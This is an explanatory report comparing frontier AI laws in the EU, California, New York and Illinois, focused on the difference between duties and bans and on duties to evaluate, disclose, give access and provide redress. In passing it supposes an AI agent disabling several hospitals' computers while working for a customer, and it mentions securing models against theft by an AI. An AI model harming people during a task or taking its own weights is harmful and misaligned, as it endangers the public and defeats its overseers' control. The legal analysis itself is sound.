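# Affirmative Duties and Prohibitions in the Regulation of Frontier AI

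## What a duty and a ban each require of an AI developer

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law that governs the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. An affirmative duty requires a developer to do something, such as test a model or report an accident, while a prohibition forbids something, such as releasing a model that could help its users kill large numbers of people. Legislators in Europe and the United States have used both, often in a single bill. The choice between them affects what a company may sell and what a government must prove when it takes that company to court.

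### Frontier models and the laws that cover them

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a very broad body of data and can then be adapted to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots and coding agents are the most familiar kind. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The paper uses "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. By the paper's own account, the definition is too loose for a statute.

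A trigger is a fact that brings a duty or a ban into force, such as a compute level, a test result or an injury. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which a company can estimate in advance. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier obligations on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵, for its strictest obligations. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, can also designate smaller models directly, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine regulatory frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS.

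Few companies cross these lines. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American firms are at the frontier and that a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Those firms include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. CSIS noted that the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, but the real count is probably higher because developers seldom publish the figure.

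Five legal texts recur in the debate. The EU AI Act of 2024 bans a list of AI practices in Article 5 and places duties on providers of general-purpose models in Chapter V. Providers who sign its voluntary Code of Practice commit to detailed measures for meeting the Chapter V duties. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a written account of which severe risks a company tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois SB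 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

All of these laws have to account for the fact that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Training usually starts with a simple objective, predicting the next fragment of text, and abilities appear as a by-product. Anderljung and colleagues reported in 2023 that overall error fell smoothly as compute grew, but that particular skills, including modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, had improved quite suddenly in several models. Other researchers dispute how sudden those jumps are.

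Whatever the outcome of that dispute, a law based on what a model can do is hard to apply in practice, because even the developer may discover the model's abilities late. A general-purpose model can attempt far more tasks than anyone could test, and its abilities keep growing after release. Customers fine-tune it, or train it further on their own data. Users discover better prompts (asking for step-by-step reasoning turned out to raise performance), and engineers connect it to search engines and other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the case of o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. It does better on many tasks when it gets more computing time, so its ability depends partly on how much someone spends on running it. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human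 help. According to CSIS, Mythos crossed a threshold that the existing voluntary frameworks were not designed to anticipate.

### Definitions, and why the wording does not settle the matter

An affirmative duty, or duty for short, legally requires a developer to do a stated thing, while a prohibition, or ban, legally forbids the developer from doing a stated thing.

A use ban prohibits certain uses of an AI system but leaves the system itself lawful. A capability ban prohibits building or releasing a system that can do a stated thing, even if no one ever uses it that way. Either kind of ban can be conditional, which means it applies only if some condition holds or lifts once someone meets a condition, as in "no release until tested."

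Duty and ban look like opposites, but in logic each is definable through the other. Write O(A) for "A is obligatory" and F(A) for "A is forbidden". Then

O(A) = F(not A), and F(A) = O(not A).

A legislature could reword any duty in a statute as a ban, or any ban as a duty, without changing what is lawful. For example, a duty to evaluate a model is also a ban on omitting the evaluation, and a ban on releasing the model is also a duty to withhold it.

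A bill can word nearly the same requirement as both a duty and a ban. The first version of the RAISE Act to pass the New York legislature, preserved in the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a model. The next subdivision prohibited them from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that obeyed either clause would usually have obeyed both.

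According to AGORA's text, SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. If a company's framework promises to hold back any model above a certain danger threshold, the duty to comply turns that promise into a conditional ban written by the company itself. The company can change the ban if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statute also directly prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This prohibition mainly supports the surrounding duties, because without it a developer could satisfy a duty to publish with false information.

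### Three practical tests

If grammar cannot separate the two kinds of requirement, their effects can. Three questions do most of the work.

A company that does nothing after a rule's trigger occurs breaches a duty but complies with a ban. Clauses of the form "before release, do A" are borderline, because a company that never releases anything never has to do A. They can be read as duties triggered by release, which a company breaches by not doing A, or as conditional bans, which it breaches by releasing the model. The remedy usually indicates which reading fits. SB 53 requires a transparency report before or at deployment and attaches civil penalties to violations. This is a duty, because a company that skips the report pays a penalty for the missing document while the model stays on the market. The original RAISE Act let the attorney general seek an injunction as well as a penalty, and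 an injunction can stop a release, which is closer to a ban.

A duty requires a developer to do a particular thing and permits any course of action compatible with doing it. For example, a company with a duty to test a model could get an alarming result and still release the model without breaching that duty. A ban rules out one course of action and permits everything else, including doing nothing. Every company within a duty's scope has to pay to comply, even if its models are harmless. A ban costs nothing to a company that never wanted to do the forbidden thing, but it may cost another company the whole value of a product.

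To show breach of a duty, an authority must prove that something is missing or inadequate. This is sometimes quick, such as when it only has to check whether a company has posted a required framework on its website. For a ban, the authority must prove that an event took place and that it had whatever quality makes it unlawful. A public release is easy to establish, but experts will disagree about whether it carried an unreasonable risk, and training or use inside the company may leave no public trace. In either case the developer holds the relevant documents, which is one reason bills that contain bans also contain duties to keep records.

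### One risk, four ways of writing the law

The differences between a duty and a ban are easier to see when both address the same risk, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. Anderljung and colleagues list this kind of help for non-experts first among their examples of dangerous capabilities, and CSIS found that every American frontier bill it examined included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form.

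The wordings below are inventions for the purpose of comparison, though each has a counterpart in a real bill.

| Form | Wording | What satisfies it | What it leaves open | What an enforcer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to evaluate | Within 30 days of finishing training, the developer shall test whether the model gives a novice material help in making a biological weapon, and shall keep the results. | Running the test and keeping the record | Everything else, including release after a bad result | The test or the record is missing or inadequate |
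| Duty of reasonable care | The developer shall take reasonable care to prevent the model from giving a novice such help. | The precautions a careful developer would take | The choice of precautions, and release if they are good enough | A careful developer would have done more |
| Conditional release ban | The developer shall not release the model if there is an unreasonable risk that it will give a novice such help. | Holding the model back, or lowering the risk first | Training, research, and release once the risk is low | A release took place, and the risk at that time was unreasonable |
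| Capability ban | No one shall build or release a model that is able to give a novice such help. | Having no such model | Models without the capability | The model has the capability |

A company that discovers its model is very good at teaching weapons work has met its duty to evaluate once it files the result. The duty produces only knowledge, and only if the test is serious. A developer could ask the model a few naive questions, record its refusals and stop there. California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53 that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to close this gap. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have had to describe how their tests dealt with later modifications of the model, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. But an enforcer who has to judge whether tests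 are adequate must do more than check that a file exists.

Reasonable care is an old idea from the law of negligence, which requires people to act as a sensible person would in their position and makes them pay for foreseeable harm if they do not. The duty doesn't specify particular acts, so the developer chooses its own precautions, and a court may decide years later whether they were enough. The duty can also amount to something like a ban. If no available safeguard would stop the model from coaching the novice, the careful course is to keep it off the market. SB 1047 contained a duty of this kind, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the state's attorney general could have sought damages for critical harms caused by a developer's failure to comply. In such a case, the attorney general would have to show both that the developer was careless and that the lack of a precaution made the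 difference to the attack.

SB 1047 contained the conditional ban as well as the duty of care. Its ban was broader than the version in the table because it covered the developer's own use of the model as well as its release, with exceptions only for training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A company could have kept studying a dangerous model but could not have used it for other work in its own laboratories.

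How hard a ban is to enforce depends on the condition the drafter picks. If the condition is "unreasonable risk", the enforcer has to argue about the model's likely effects. Other bans depend on whether the developer followed a procedure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a federal proposal that would prohibit deployment of a covered model unless its developer complies with a government evaluation programme. To enforce that, the government only has to show that the company did not comply, and doesn't have to prove anything about what the model can do. The procedural ban is therefore much easier to enforce, but it guarantees less, because a company can comply and still deploy a dangerous model unless the programme has the power to refuse.

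The capability ban requires no judgment about whether a developer took reasonable care. Good safeguards are no defence, and neither is withholding the model from release. The nearest real counterpart is a federal bill from September 2026, which its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, capabilities matching or exceeding human ones across a broad range of tasks. If a ban of this type were applied to biological weapons, a developer could breach it without knowing, because the capability may come to light only after training or after someone attaches new tools. The forbidden ability also overlaps with useful ones. Anderljung and colleagues observed that whether a model's behaviour is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that nobody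 can see during development. A model that can explain a pathogen to a vaccine researcher can probably explain it to others.

To prove a violation of a capability ban, the enforcer needs access to the model and people skilled enough to draw the capability out of it, and a failed attempt does not show that the capability is absent. The phrase about easy modification also requires someone to judge what the model would do after changes that nobody has yet made. The bill's scope is already disputed. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in Reason, argues from the sponsors' own account that AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. Whether or not that reading is right, a developer cannot tell whether it is obeying a capability ban without testing for the capability, so the ban implicitly requires developers to evaluate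 their models.

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would apply to the novice who tries to make one but require nothing of the developer. It would add little, since making a biological weapon is already a crime in many countries.

### Precision and timing are separate questions

Two other distinctions run through debates about AI law, and people often fold them into the choice between duties and bans.

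Legal requirements differ in precision. Lawyers use "rule" both for any legal requirement and for one that fixes in advance what counts as compliance, so "precise rule" is a clearer term for the second sense. An open standard instead states an aim or a quality of conduct and leaves a regulator or court to decide what it requires in a particular case. In 1992, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow described the difference as one of timing, in which lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards.

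*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to frontier AI. It describes a spectrum from principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to precise rules, such as a requirement to run evaluations according to a specified protocol. Precise rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Open principles adapt better and suit cases where the regulator does not yet know which conduct would serve its goal, but they create uncertainty and are harder to enforce. Schuett and colleagues stress that different requirements in the same law can sit at different points on the spectrum.

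Duties and bans can both be precise or open. SB 53's duty to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it is fairly precise, while the duty to take reasonable care is among the most open in law. The federal proposal precisely bans deployment outside the evaluation programme, but the original RAISE Act's ban on deployment that creates an unreasonable risk is open. The flexibility credited to duties and the clarity credited to bans therefore often come from how precisely the rule is written, and would remain if a duty were rewritten as a ban or a ban as a duty.

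The history of the RAISE Act shows how open standards and bans get mixed up. Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the bill's openness, writing in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the article with disclosure duties modelled on California's and left out the ban on risky deployment. New York gave up both the open standard and the ban, though a narrower amendment could have kept the ban and spelled out what made a risk unreasonable.

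The other distinction is between regulation before harm, which applies whether or not anyone has been injured, and liability after harm, which makes a company pay once someone has been. Both duties and bans can take either form. A developer that fails to publish its framework violates SB 53 even if no one is harmed, while damages for careless conduct under SB 1047 required a critical harm. Under the original RAISE Act, the attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first forbidden deployment and up to $30 million for a later one, even if no one had been hurt. A different legislature could have written the same ban with compensation for victims as the only remedy.

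Legislators can even relax a prohibition for developers that fulfill certain duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026 and separate from SB 315, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Under that bill, a company that published both documents could carelessly but not recklessly release the model that taught the novice and not be liable to the victims.

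## Duties to evaluate models and disclose the results

The Illinois liability bill would reward developers for publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report. California already requires both from its largest developers, and New York and Illinois soon will. The European Union requires similar documents, but developers send them mainly to its regulator. The easiest way to compare these laws is to follow one model from training to its first accident.

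Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text, then another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scored attempts at tasks. The model passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ early in the first stage. California counts both stages, according to AGORA's text of SB 53, so the model's total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is just over the state's threshold of 10²⁶. The company's revenue also exceeds $500 million, the threshold for California's heavier obligations. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, and Illinois modelled SB 315 on the California and New York laws.

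A threshold of 10²⁵ covers many more models than one of 10²⁶. Epoch AI placed three models above the higher threshold, and CSIS counted about fifteen more between the two. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties, but in a statement printed with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU threshold within a few years.

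In December 2026, only the European and Californian duties are in force. The EU duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois law will apply in two stages. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), whistleblower protections and mandatory disclosures to the state begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028.

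### Before release: the framework and the risk assessment

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that provide models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. These companies must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article does not mention a safety framework.

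The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for meeting these broad duties, beginning with a framework. A company that signs the Code must define tiers of risk, say which risks it will accept, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, because Article 55 binds everyone in its scope.

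SB 53 makes the framework the central duty. The statute lists ten topics that a large developer must address in it, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer decides how to address each one. It must explain how it sets its thresholds, for example, but the law does not set them. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

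The two systems also differ in how they require companies to assess risk. Under the Code, the company runs light tests throughout development, at trigger points such as a given amount of training compute, and a full assessment before release. In the full assessment, it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

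SB 53 requires a company to describe in its framework how it will assess catastrophic risk and then to follow that description, but it contains no separate duty to evaluate a model. The AI Office can object that a company's tests fell short of the state of the art, because Article 55 sets that standard. California's attorney general would instead have to show that the tests fell short of the company's own description, or that the company failed to publish what the law requires or misled the public about it. Under the Code, the EU's assessment also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the American bills leave out.

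The laws differ most on whether outsiders must take part. The Code requires independent evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require a developer only to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. Illinois will require a yearly audit of whether the company complied with its obligations. The audit does not test what a model can do, and a company could pass it with a weak framework that it followed faithfully.

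### At release and after an accident

When the company is ready to release its model, it owes the EU and California different documents. A signatory to the Code sends the AI Office a Model Report before the model goes on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the report describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced its systemic risks. The public may see only a summary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says companies should publish summaries when this is needed to reduce risks, and the Act protects the trade secrets in the full version.

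California requires every frontier developer to publish a report on its website when it releases a new model, or earlier. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can include this information in the "system card" that companies already publish with new models. They may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years.

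California requires the report only when a company deploys a model. The statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, so a company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff does not have to publish a report on it. The company must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies.

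Suppose the model, working as an agent for a customer, disables the computers of several hospitals. If this counts as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the Code gives the company two days to report it. The Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California allows fifteen days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. However, California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow and would exclude most disruptions without deaths or injuries.

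New York allows 72 hours. Accounts of the Illinois deadline differ. CSIS gives fifteen days, while a summary of the bill in Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* gives 72 hours.

| | EU Article 55 and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
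| Main threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the AI Office | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for heavier duties | Same as California | Modelled on California and New York |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used | Yearly independent audit |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours or 15 days (accounts differ) |
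| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Maximum penalties are much higher in the EU than in California or Illinois. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the European maximum at 3% of turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million. For the company in the example, that would be $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists higher penalties in Illinois for repeated violations, but they are still small for a company of this size. Bad publicity is probably a greater threat to an American developer than the fine.

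### What nine frameworks share, and the dispute over outside evaluators

These four regimes differ in their details but have much in common. A CSIS analysis that runs to June 2026 compares them with California's vetoed SB 1047, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, AI companies' voluntary commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a model law proposed by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it at least in part, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Nearly all also call for security measures, and most protect whistleblowers, although New York removed that protection from the RAISE Act.

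CSIS attributes the agreement more to shared participants than to European influence. The same few companies lobbied everywhere, and some of the same experts advised on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the group that wrote the Code's measures on reducing technical risk. CSIS also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", as New York and Massachusetts moved towards its text after California enacted it. CSIS calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator. Agreement on them shows what legislators and companies could accept, but it is weak evidence that the measures work.

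The three states' laws may already function as a national standard, since Illinois lawmakers estimate that those states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A bipartisan draft bill in Congress from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, builds on the same core duties but would override state laws on AI development for three years.

The agreement does not extend to third-party evaluation. The first version of the RAISE Act required it, but legislators removed the requirement after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. In Europe, Bengio argued that companies should not "grade their own homework," while companies complained that the Code's version of the duty went beyond the AI Act.

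Illinois kept its audit, and CSIS does not explain why. One reason may be that the largest developers did not resist. Particle News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups objected to its effects on liability, standards and open-source work. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously. The delay until 2028 may also have made the audit easier to accept. This evidence doesn't prove what changed the legislators' minds, but it suggests that the industry's opposition to outside scrutiny is neither uniform nor fixed.

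The dispute over self-grading can obscure the drawbacks of audits. CSIS points out that Illinois and Michigan would place obligations on evaluators as well as developers, and could penalize evaluators who fail to meet them. Many evaluators are small groups of independent researchers, so the threat of penalties could discourage the people needed to carry out the audits.

### What makes a reporting duty enforceable

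A reporting duty is enforceable if someone outside the company can tell when the company has broken it and can then act. The law therefore has to specify who receives the report (a particular body or the public), what triggers it, when it is due, and the consequence for failing to send it. California's incident-reporting duty specifies all four. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days of discovering it, and a large developer that fails to do so faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

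Other duties are weaker because one element is vague or missing. Michigan's bill, as CSIS describes it, lets the developer decide whether and how to report incidents, which leaves no firm trigger or deadline. Article 55 requires companies to report "without undue delay", but lawyers could dispute what that means. The Code removes this ambiguity for companies that sign it by setting deadlines in days. California's duty to summarise the risks of internal use is weak on timing, because the company can specify a slower schedule as long as it is reasonable.

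SB 53's penalties also have a gap. Every frontier developer, including companies with revenue below $500 million, must publish basic facts when it releases a model and report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations and concealed an incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not use that clause to fine it.

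The trigger for reporting is the hardest element to write well. If the deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, a company with poor monitoring will discover less and report less. To address this, the Code's deadlines also cover incidents that the company has reasonable grounds to suspect its model caused, and its preamble says companies should start keeping relevant records before anything goes wrong, because the evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an accident. The preamble adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to delay.

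Who can check a report depends on who receives it. Anyone can see whether a company has posted a framework on its website. But California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. This protects sensitive details, but the public must rely on an agency that may never have examined a frontier model to check the reports.

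### The AI Office's first requests

After August 2025, the European AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, informal exchanges in which companies explained their practices. The European Commission still describes these as its first tool of choice. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal letters, under the heading "Simple request for information". The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers.

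Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission did not name the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the recipients included some developers of the most advanced models. She added that the safety request did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months.

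Most of the Commission's letters concerned copyright. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many had published very little or nothing. The Commission wrote to companies that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions.

The safety questions were closer to Article 55. The Commission asked how companies secure their models and buildings to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. A company can't answer these questions well by sending its framework alone.

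A company that ignores a simple request is not fined immediately, but the Commission can send a further request and penalize the company for failing to answer that one. The Commission can also test the model itself, order the company to reduce a risk, and finally fine it for breaking the underlying duties. In October, the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving their AI agents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was still assessing the replies as of 6 December. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January.

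It is too early to say whether the process will change what companies do. It has shown that a duty to publish is easy for the regulator to start with, because outsiders can see when a training-data summary is missing. The safety questions will take more expertise to judge, and the AI Office may not have enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

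### Can developers loosen the rules they write?

SB 53 holds a developer to its own framework, so specific promises carry the most legal risk and the developer has a reason to promise little. A company that commits to halt training at a certain danger level risks a penalty if it continues, while one that commits only to "consider appropriate measures" risks almost nothing.

A company can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic's earlier safety framework committed it to pause if a model's dangers exceeded its safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. SB 53 was already in force, but it neither requires such a commitment nor forbids a company to remove one. Because a company has 30 days to publish and justify a change to its framework, it could work under looser terms for up to a month before the public learned of them.

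There are good reasons to let developers revise their frameworks. Tests go out of date, and a law that fixed them in place would force companies to keep running evaluations that are no longer useful. Publication also lets employees, customers and legislators see when a company weakens its commitments, which it might otherwise do quietly. And a company may act cautiously without a binding promise, as Anthropic did when it limited the release of Mythos to selected organisations two months after dropping its commitment. But CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have chosen differently.

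The European system offers a stronger reply to the objection because it does not rely on the framework alone. The Code also lets companies make changes if they record what they changed and why, but the result must remain at least state of the art, and Article 55 applies whatever the framework contains. California could do something similar without dictating every test, by setting a minimum standard or requiring companies to give notice before they weaken a commitment. As the law stands, the objection is largely right about SB 53 but applies much less to the EU's rules.

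### When disclosure becomes paperwork

Even an unchanging framework may have little effect on a company's behaviour. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. SaferAI rated companies that had published frameworks, and the best scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management. Both ratings predate SB 53 and reflect the raters' own standards, but they show that a company can publish a framework and still do little of what outsiders would expect.

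In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter to European leaders from three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding obligations in the EU's rules depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results.

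Defenders of disclosure can reply that a written statement gives an enforcer something to check. Under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, an internal email that contradicts a published assessment could become evidence. Whistleblowers can supply such evidence, and California protects employees who do. The AI Office also has a secure reporting channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But California's ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a company can run poor tests and report them honestly.

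Without access to the model and the underlying results, an outside reader of a transparency report can judge little more than whether it is complete and consistent. Illinois's audit provides some of the missing verification, but its value will depend on whether auditors examine the tests themselves or only confirm that someone completed them. Experiments in other industries suggest that it also matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

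### The compelled-speech objection

In the United States, a company can also challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial information in commercial advertising, as long as the requirement was reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company give its opinion on a contested subject.

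In 2024, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The same year, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it upheld an order blocking a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful material. An AI developer could argue that requiring a report on catastrophic risk likewise forces it to express a view on a disputed question.

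The most direct test so far concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal district court declined to block the law while the case continued. This was a trial court's preliminary decision, so it did not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional. The law also requires developers to disclose facts about data, which is easier to defend under *Zauderer* than requiring a company to disclose its judgement about a future disaster.

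Some parts of SB 53 are probably more vulnerable to legal challenge than others. A model's release date and supported languages are plain facts, and an incident report describes an event. The framework and the risk summaries are more exposed because they contain predictions and value judgements. However, they concern the safety of the company's own product, whereas the social media laws required companies to judge other people's speech. The developer also chooses its own thresholds and wording, so the state does not dictate a message. If a court struck down part of SB 53, a severability clause would keep the rest in force, so California could lose the power to demand published risk assessments and still collect incident reports.

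## Duties to give access and to provide redress

An incident report contains only what the developer knows and is willing to write down. A duty to give access lets someone outside the company examine the model or the company's records and reach their own conclusions. A duty to provide redress lets someone harmed by the model demand an explanation or compensation. Companies owe these duties to particular people or bodies, so the value of each duty depends on who can invoke it and what they can demand.

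### A regulator with a legal power

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest right of access of any law described so far. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the documents it has already requested are not enough. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can then request access, stating its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal.

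Article 92 mentions programming interfaces, source code and other "appropriate technical means", which left the extent of the Commission's access open to dispute. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settles much of this. The Commission may ask for a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), for access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may also make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, presumably so that the company cannot study the tests. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

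The Commission can act on what it finds. Asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

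The Commission appears not to have used Article 92 yet. The November open letter that Uuk summarised urged it to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. A shortage of technical staff may be holding it back, although Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

### Testing by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American body access to major new models before and after release. A company that stopped cooperating would lose goodwill but would not breach a statutory duty to give access.

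Voluntary testing can still produce useful results. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which could have helped an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A company that expected a fine might have been more cautious about sharing information.

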